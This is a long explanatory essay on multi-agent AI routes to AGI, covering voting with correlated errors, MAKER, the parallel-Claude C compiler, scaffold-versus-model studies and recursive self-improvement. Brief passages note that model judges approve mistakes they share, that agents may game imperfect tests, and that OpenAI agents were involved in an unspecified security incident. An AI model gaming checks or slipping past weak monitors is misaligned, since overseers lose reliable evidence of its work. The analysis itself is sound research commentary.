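| Catches 99% of errors | 99% | 90% |

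The retries add little work, because only about one step in a hundred needs one. But the calculation treats each retry as independent of earlier failures. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may make the same mistake each time, and then a good check can only stop the job.

### Voting, and why copies gain less from it

Where no check exists, several agents can attempt the same step and the system can take the majority answer. If three independent agents are each right 90% of the time, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two in another 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If each agent is right 99% of the time, having three agents vote on each step raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 97%, but uses three times the computation.

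Copies of one model aren't independent, though, because they share weaknesses. Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. A vote of three is then right about 94% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 95%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. If each copy stays more likely to be right than wrong, shared influences only slow the gain in accuracy from adding copies. But in any situation that makes most of the copies wrong together, the vote will be wrong however many copies take part.

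A rough formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The test counted the answer most of 100 human annotators chose as correct, and many questions were ambiguous,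 so some of the "errors" were differences of opinion.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, even though the models came from three different companies. Two small judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Mixing in weaker models made the errors more varied, but the mixed panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time.

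Stronger models may share more errors because they no longer make the easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong mislead them all in the same way. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across more than 350 older models. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared evidence can also lead models to make the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that three models with about 82% accuracy gained almost nothing from voting, typically because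 the documents they retrieved were ambiguous or misleading.

How much voting helps varies a great deal. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that for agents with 80% accuracy, an unlimited vote would leave 21% to 90% of the original error, depending on which models are paired. Unanimity can be strong evidence in some fields. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, but they were on six of 198 hard science questions. At least four of those six errors came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had adopted.

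When the majority is wrong, the right answer is often among the losing votes. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that 16 samples from one model contained the right answer 87.7% of the time, while the majority was right 78.4% of the time. A reliable way to recognise correct answers would therefore improve accuracy more than additional votes would, but agreement among samples is a poor substitute for such a method. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that the level of agreement among a few samples could not show which hard science problems a small model should vote on.

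### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when the steps are easy and the mistakes are scattered slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to exploit this. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models working alone usually managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

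MAKER uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position. Both go into the next prompt, so no agent has to work with a long history.

At each step, the system keeps asking for answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the correct one wins with probability

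1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model erred once in 1,000 moves, it would have essentially no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, would raise it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

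MAKER also discards any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and has the model generate another. The model's error rate rose to around 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because its reasoning had become confused. When the researchers repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps. Errors were otherwise close to independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both. The full run solved the puzzle without a mistake, though one step took 18 rounds of voting.

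This is convincing evidence that a high error rate per step doesn't by itself rule out very long tasks. But people decided what counted as a step and supplied the strategy. Dividing the work was the larger contribution, since models usually suggest the same strategy when asked. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, which they distinguish from insight into how to solve a problem. They accept that a program could solve the puzzle. An agent that wrote and ran such a program would replace a million risky steps with a short piece of code that it could test.

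MAKER also depends on properties that most work lacks. A few lines of text describe the whole state of the puzzle, and each position has one correct next move, so the system can count identical answers. Two good drafts of the same paragraph in a legal brief would rarely match word for word. In an early extension of MAKER, agents propose and vote on ways to divide a problem into smaller ones. The results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but people already know how to break multiplication into smaller steps.

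### How reliable are the easy steps?

Dividing work into simple steps helps only if models do simple things reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

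That drop is about what multiplication predicts, since four independent attempts that each have a 96% to 98% chance of success would all succeed 85% to 92% of the time. The same models got at least one attempt in four right on every group, so they evidently had the ability but applied it inconsistently. Retrying and voting could fix many of these errors. They would probably help less with images, because mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

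The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once. It also doesn't let models use tools or recheck their answers, as an agent normally could. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Still, a 2% error rate on simple steps would ruin most 100-step jobs if nothing caught the errors.

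### What goes wrong between agents

Real projects also fail in ways that a success rate per step doesn't capture. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of these failures. Experts read records of agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled many more records. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The failures fall into three groups:

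- *System design.* An agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps or loses track of the conversation.
- *Misalignment between agents.* One agent withholds information, ignores another's input or proceeds when it should have asked a question.
- *Task verification.* The team stops too early, or approves a result that is wrong.

MAKER avoids most of these by giving its agents almost no freedom. Agents in less rigid teams have to pass unfinished work to one another in ordinary language, and later agents may trust it too much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents forecasting an event. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts and talked a correct minority out of its view. Adding a reviewer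 can therefore make a team less accurate, although an orchestrator that compares its workers' answers usually limits the spread of errors.

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. But they also found better organisation hard to achieve. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in the first version of their study, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, clearer roles and different orchestration were not enough. Models have improved a great deal since then, and better models evidently help, whether or not they are sufficient. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three newer models doing diagnostic work, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, consistently had fewer failures. Verification failures were also a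 strong sign that the whole task would fail.

More recently, researchers have tried to identify the agent or step responsible for a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes a method that deliberately inserts faults into agents' work and trains a small model to trace them. This could reduce the work of recovery, since a team that can locate a mistake has to redo only what depended on it. A newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), is meant to help detect trouble early, but it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Some of the same lapses may be common in successful discussions, so a monitor built from the catalogue could raise many false alarms.

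### What tests did for a C compiler

In software, testing the product is a better remedy for bad handovers. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language in early 2026. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

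The team had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and released the claim. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept written progress notes. They produced about 1,400 output tokens for each line in the finished compiler. Since a line of code usually takes about a dozen tokens, nearly all of their output went into reasoning, commands and code that was later removed or rewritten. The chain of work contained many errors and dead ends, but tests kept most of them out of the compiler.

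Carlini put most of his effort into those tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic testing of every change.

Tests also made it possible to divide the work. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was one giant task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for a random selection of most of the files and the new compiler for the rest. If Linux worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. This let each agent look for bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents needed to test the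 whole system as well as its parts.

The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites, but even with every optimisation switched on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with none. Its own assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of producing a program, were still buggy. The agents also could not write a component that Linux needs to start on some processors. Their attempt produced more than 60 kilobytes of code where the limit was 32, so the compiler used GCC for that part. The agents could tell from the size limit that they had failed, but it didn't help them find a solution.

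Other faults were harder to test for. Carlini judged the code reasonable but well below an expert's standard. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed it and was generally impressed. Lattner argued that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates coding. Newer models could surely do better on all these points, but the project would have gone differently for any model, however capable, without decades of human-written tests and a working compiler to compare against.

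### Which work is cheap to check?

A long chain of agent work is easiest to keep accurate when checking a result takes much less work than producing it and happens soon enough for the agent to try again. Mathematics and software often meet both conditions. In many other jobs, only some parts are easy to check.

| Work | Cheap check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
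| Replacing an old program | Comparison with the old program's output | Whether anyone can maintain the new code |
| Bookkeeping | Whether the accounts balance | Whether a payment was justified |
| Legal brief | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument will persuade a judge |
| Business strategy | Almost none in time to help | Nearly everything that matters |

In the first two rows, extra agents and retries can turn an unreliable model into a fairly reliable system. In the last row, they mostly produce more strategies to choose between. A second model can judge them, but the measurements by Hossain and colleagues suggest it will often approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

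This limits what long chains can contribute to general intelligence. In MAKER and the compiler project, people built the framework the agents worked within and knew what a correct result looked like. A system taking on unfamiliar work would need to decide for itself what counts as correct, the same difficulty the builder agent faced.

People have no easy way to check strategy or legal argument either. They rely on colleagues' reviews, on experience and on noticing that something looks wrong, yet human organisations still complete projects with millions of steps. A network of agents could qualify as AGI with the same imperfect methods if its members noticed different problems. Copies of one model tend to notice the same problems, so when work is hard to check, a hundred copies may catch few more errors than two or three.

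## Does the ability come from the architecture or the model?

If copies of a model share its blind spots, they may also share the limits of its ability. The central objection to the agent route is that running a model in a loop with tools and other agents only helps it use abilities it already has. Similarly, a quiet office, a good dictionary and an assistant will help a French translator work faster and make fewer mistakes, but they won't teach her Japanese.

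A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so some calculations are beyond it, however well it is trained. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that connecting an unmodified language model to a memory it can read and write removes this limit, and that the combination can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. The objection that the architecture adds no ability is therefore false if taken literally. But the combination needs a program to do anything useful, and Schuurmans had to write the instructions the model followed. The more serious version of the objection is that an agent's knowledge of what to do next comes from the model's training.

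### Thirty years of the same loop

The agent loop has changed much less since the 1990s than what runs inside it, so comparing older agents with current ones is a rough test of where the ability comes from. Agents in the 1990s, such as those in the air-traffic system OASIS, chose their own actions, exchanged messages and worked in organised groups. But nobody could have used OASIS's agents in a car plant without rewriting their belief-desire-intention plans.

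Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, put GPT-4 inside a similar loop. A user typed in a goal, such as researching a market, and the program had the model list subtasks, carry one out, save the result and choose the next. Unlike the agents of the 1990s, it could attempt almost anything, but it seldom finished anything substantial. It repeated searches, lost track of the goal or kept adding subtasks. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at a few minutes, but people were giving Auto-GPT goals that would have taken them days.

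Codex runs much the same loop today and often completes a day's programming. The sequence suggests that language models gave agents their breadth, and that better models let them keep going. But developers also lengthened context windows, improved the tools and trained models to use them, which may explain some of the improvement. Nor does the sequence show that a model would be enough on its own, since GPT-4 in a chat window could explain how to fix a bug but couldn't open the file.

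### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation for histories like this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and more general methods that use far more computation eventually overtake these programs. Chess programs built around human strategy lost to programs that searched more deeply. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from data beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows.

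The bitter lesson could also apply to teams with hand-designed roles. A developer who divides agents into a planner, a coder and a critic builds in a theory of how software work should be organised. Noam Brown applied the bitter lesson to agent harnesses in June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Understanding AI reports that he thought most attempts to make agents cooperate needed too much guidance to scale.

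Until October 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, expected that getting agents to work as a group would take careful construction, much like building a company. He now says in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he "fell prey to The Bitter Lesson". Companies had built elaborate systems to feed models the right information before models learned to look for it themselves, and people had written long chains of prompts before models got better at planning the steps. He thinks the same is happening with organisation. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

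Mollick suggests organising is easier for agents because much of human management deals with problems agents mostly don't have, such as competing for promotion or guarding information. He also doubts that they can yet replace large amounts of human work, and doesn't know how well self-organising agents would handle the long, dull tasks that fill most of an organisation's time. His examples show that a model can set up a team without much help, but not that thirteen agents wrote a better article than one would have, or that the model divided the work well.

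People also still do a lot of design, though of a different kind. Carlini wrote tests for his compiler agents, and MAKER made its million correct moves on a task that people had divided into steps.

Sutton's argument counts against deciding in advance what each agent should do. It is compatible with swarms, because ten thousand agents trying different approaches are conducting a search, one of the two methods he favours. A believer in patchwork AGI can accept the argument and let agents form the network themselves, but then the models must supply the skill to do so. This leads back to the objection that a good enough orchestrator would already be the AGI.

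### Training models to work together

OpenAI now tries to train some of that skill into the model. According to Understanding AI, the company sometimes trains models in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". One obstacle was that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone. Asked how OpenAI overcame this, he mostly credited more general and more powerful models.

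Two familiar difficulties in multi-agent reinforcement learning may also have contributed. If a team of ten agents receives one reward for succeeding, the reward doesn't show whose message helped. Each agent also has to learn to work with teammates whose behaviour changes as they learn.

The training seems to have had some effect, since the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 security incident divided up their work unprompted.

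In *Noam Brown*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Brown describes teamwork as a way for models to do more thinking in parallel. One agent could think for longer instead, but people don't want to wait three years for an answer. He considers the parallel version less efficient because no single agent has all the context. On this account, a swarm mainly saves time. However, a team finished the game LP85, while a single agent with the same total number of actions almost never did, which is some evidence that a swarm can do more than save time.

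Training of this kind also makes the dispute harder to settle. If a newly trained model can organise a swarm and GPT-4 couldn't with the same messaging tools, the difference is in the model's weights. But the model could not have learned to cooperate without other agents to practise with, so the architecture helped produce the ability.

### Debates inside a single model

Some of what a team does may already happen inside one model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models not trained to reason at length. They then used another language model to check the text produced on the way to each answer for signs of conversation, such as posing a question and answering it, or setting one view against another. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more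 likely than that of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. These figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly generated objections and alternatives to its own proposals, while DeepSeek-V3 generated neither and reached a wrong answer. The language model acting as judge identified five distinct "perspectives" in a reasoning record of this kind, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

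To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model that was linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers became more conversational. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training.

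The evidence that this amounts to a society is weaker. The judge could estimate the number of speakers in real human debates with the names removed, but this shows only that it can tell voices apart when there are several. In the Countdown experiment, amplifying a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Most of the doubling therefore came from something specific to surprise, perhaps a readiness to stop and reconsider.

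Both sides can cite the result as support. Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, take it as evidence that good reasoning is a social process. They point out that today's models produce only a single conversation, whereas effective human groups have hierarchy, specialists and planned disagreement. They want to build those features into teams of agents. An opponent can reply that one model learned to hold the debate by itself when rewarded only for right answers, so nobody needs to build the team. In the tests with equal computation, a single agent generally matched teams at text-based reasoning, which supports the opponent for that kind of work. But all the voices in one model share the same weights and context, and an outside agent with different training could notice something they would all miss.

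### Changing one part at a time

A more direct way to study the dispute is to change the scaffold while keeping the same model, or the reverse. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on real software bugs. They also reran many of the same combinations unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as an unchanged rerun.

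Two of the scaffolds tested differ greatly in design. Claude Code has long instructions, specialised file tools and automatic compaction, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model one command-line tool and doesn't manage its context. Averaged over four models and roughly 450 tasks, their success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. Changing the model made a much larger difference. In Claude Code, the weakest model solved 10 or 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37.

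Some combinations of scaffold and model did behave differently. A third scaffold, OpenCode, was eight to nine points behind the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A bad scaffold can evidently hide most of what a model can do. But once a scaffold is good enough, further work on it may add little. In another study Liu and Han cite, 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with the same model, while token use nearly doubled.

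Other studies disagree about how much the model matters relative to the scaffold. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two scaffolds, and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a much smaller difference on 50 tasks, where changing the scaffold moved success rates by up to eight points and changing the model moved them by four to ten. (The scaffold had a far larger effect on token use, which differed fortyfold per solved task.) But Shi and colleagues' models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Vats and Golev compared two models of similar strength.

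The choice of models can change the answer even within one study. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) provides a method for dividing the variation in such scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, and how well particular models and scaffolds suit each other. Applying this method to the average scores from *Harness-Bench* gives these results.

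| Models included | Due to the model | Due to the scaffold | Due to the pairing, or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Qwen scored 65.1 in one scaffold and 25.9 in another, so leaving it out removes much of the variation due to how models and scaffolds are paired. Gemma scored poorly in every scaffold, and leaving it out too makes the remaining models look alike. Each combination ran only once, so the results can't separate the effect of pairing from chance. No single percentage therefore measures how much of an agent's ability comes from its model. A more reliable finding is that stronger models' average scores depended less on the scaffold, although how often they completed every part of a task still varied.

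For a route to AGI, it is more useful to know what the architecture and the model each contribute as both improve. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, allows a rough comparison between two OpenAI models released within months of each other. The first row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

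| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The highest score is 92 points above the lowest. If the model is changed first and then the scaffold, the model adds 55 points and the scaffold adds 37. In the opposite order, the model adds 62 and the scaffold about 30. The model therefore accounts for 60% to 67% of the improvement. The 38.3% is less certain than the other figures because OpenAI ran that test itself. OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), implies a starting score of about 13% rather than 7.8%, so the two numbers in the first row probably come from different sets of games or different conditions.

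A third of the gain is a lot for a change of scaffold, but this change added no strategy or specialist knowledge. It preserved the model's reasoning after each action, which the standard scaffold discards apart from any notes the model chooses to keep. Human-written strategies have transferred badly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, with a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

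These experiments mostly concern the scaffold around one agent, so they can't show what a large network of agents would add. They suggest that general-purpose improvements, such as better memory, are more promising than rules for particular tasks. ARC Prize expects the best of these ideas to be built into the models themselves, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

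### Learning that lasts

Critics of the agent route often name specific abilities that they think no arrangement of current models can supply. Sutton names continual learning. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, in another instance of the bitter lesson. His argument implies that general ability will come from neither the scaffold nor the current kind of model. A month earlier, according to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would arrive when AIs had continuous learning.

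The usual remedy is to store what an agent learns outside the model, and some tests of this are encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game when its reasoning was kept, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a method by Alexis Fox and colleagues that won first place for research papers in this year's competition. It gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which the model can search by writing code. Liu and Han cite a context-management package that nearly doubled a small model's score when the model was limited to 20,000 tokens at a time.

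All of these help an agent remember what happened earlier in the same task, while a skill library is meant to last beyond it. Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft using GPT-4, wrote a short program for each new thing it needed to do and saved the ones that worked in a library. When its developers moved it to a new world, it completed four unfamiliar tasks faster with the library than without it. Auto-GPT failed at all four on its own but completed some with Voyager's library.

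This is a lasting gain in skill with no change to the model's weights, which is more than the objection seems to allow. But when Voyager's developers tested the same design with GPT-3.5 writing the programs, the GPT-4 version obtained 5.7 times as many different items. The library could store only what the model could invent. Minecraft also suits the method, because a skill can be written as a program and the game shows whether it worked.

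Many human skills are hard to write down. An agent can note that a supplier's invoices put the month before the day, but it can't easily describe how to tell from an X-ray whether a weld is sound, which an inspector learns from hundreds of corrected examples. The agent could save the examples, but it would have to find and reread the relevant ones each time, and it might still not see what the inspector sees. A good test would be to give an agent a hundred related jobs, then compare its work on the last one with that of a copy that has no notes. If the notes made little difference, the agent would have learned little from the experience it recorded.

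### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's agents lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. He argues that planning requires such predictions and that learning to predict text is a poor way to learn to make them, because text records only a small part of how the physical world behaves. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

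Until recently, ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support him. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a May 2026 analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models noticed what individual actions did but couldn't combine the observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout.

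Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. By September, GPT-6 Astra was turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and using those rules to plan. ARC Prize calls these rule sets symbolic world models. New language models produced them without the different kind of system LeCun wants to build.

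A scaffold can help by letting a model write down its predictions and test them. An agent might write a small program that simulates a game, compare the program's output with the real game, and correct the program when the two differ. It could also use an existing simulator, for example to test a bridge design. This works where a few exact rules govern the situation, as in ARC's games. But nobody has a simulator for how a customer will react to a late delivery, and a robot folding laundry must use what its cameras show to predict how the cloth will move. LeCun's objection is now weaker for planning in general, but models' continuing mistakes in visual perception suggest that it still applies to physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

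### Learning unfamiliar tasks quickly

François Chollet's objection is about efficiency. By the standard of ARC Prize, which he co-founded, an AGI would have to learn anything that people can learn, and with no more effort than they need. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by comparing the number of actions an AI needs with the number needed by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. For a level that the AI completes, the score is

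(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Thinking costs nothing under this formula, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

The best scores in the standard scaffold have risen quickly. In March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months later. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the December results with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in one that keeps its reasoning.

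Chollet accepts some help from scaffolds. In July he said that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, but that software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format was not. He argues that a person can learn these games without task-specific guidance, so an AGI should be able to do the same. The rule seems right for a test of general ability, and it would apply equally to a network of agents. If the network included a specialist agent for every type of puzzle, its score would reflect how well its designers had anticipated the test.

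A purpose-built system can score well without a leading closed model. Entries in the ARC-AGI-3 contest for independent teams have to run offline, so they can't call on those models. Tufa Labs still won with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard scaffold, although the two may not have played the same games. Faisal attributes this year's progress partly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new puzzle as it works. This lets an architecture supply learning that its model lacks. Such systems are designed for puzzles of this kind, so it is unknown whether they could also learn an office job.

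A similar doubt applies to the leading models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games without using the actual ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

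## Could agents reach AGI by doing AI research?

Companies that build AI already use it to write most of their code, so the models that take ARC Prize's next benchmark will partly be the work of earlier models. Agents could therefore lead to AGI indirectly, by doing research that produces a generally intelligent model, even if they are not generally intelligent themselves, alone or together. This route is compatible with the main objection to agent architectures, that general ability comes from the model, because the agents would be working to improve the model.

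AI already helps improve AI on a small scale. GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The same money can now pay for 25% more computation, some of which can run agents that look for further savings. Researchers call the full loop, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help, recursive self-improvement. This loop could speed up, run at a steady pace or fade away, depending on how fast improvements become harder to find.

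### When would the loop speed up?

Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the AI performance developers get from a fixed amount of computing power, and g is the rate at which A grows. L is the total research labour of people and AI systems. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when labour increases, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises, and c is a constant that depends on the units.

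Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this equation to a future in which AI does all the research. If a software improvement halves the computing power that each agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents. L then rises in proportion to A, so L = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

g = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

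When λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. When they are equal, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. When λ is smaller, growth slows even though the number of automated researchers keeps rising, so full automation alone is not enough to produce an explosion.

Forecasters make different assumptions about λ. Naam describes an illustration by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. That makes λ equal to 1, so progress accelerates only if β is below 1. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. At that λ, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6 (2^1.4).

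The table keeps β at 1.01 and shows what happens each time A doubles.

| λ | Effect on the growth rate | Time until A doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Rises by 31% | 24% shorter |
| 1.00 | Falls by less than 1% | Almost unchanged |
| 0.60 | Falls by 25% | 33% longer |

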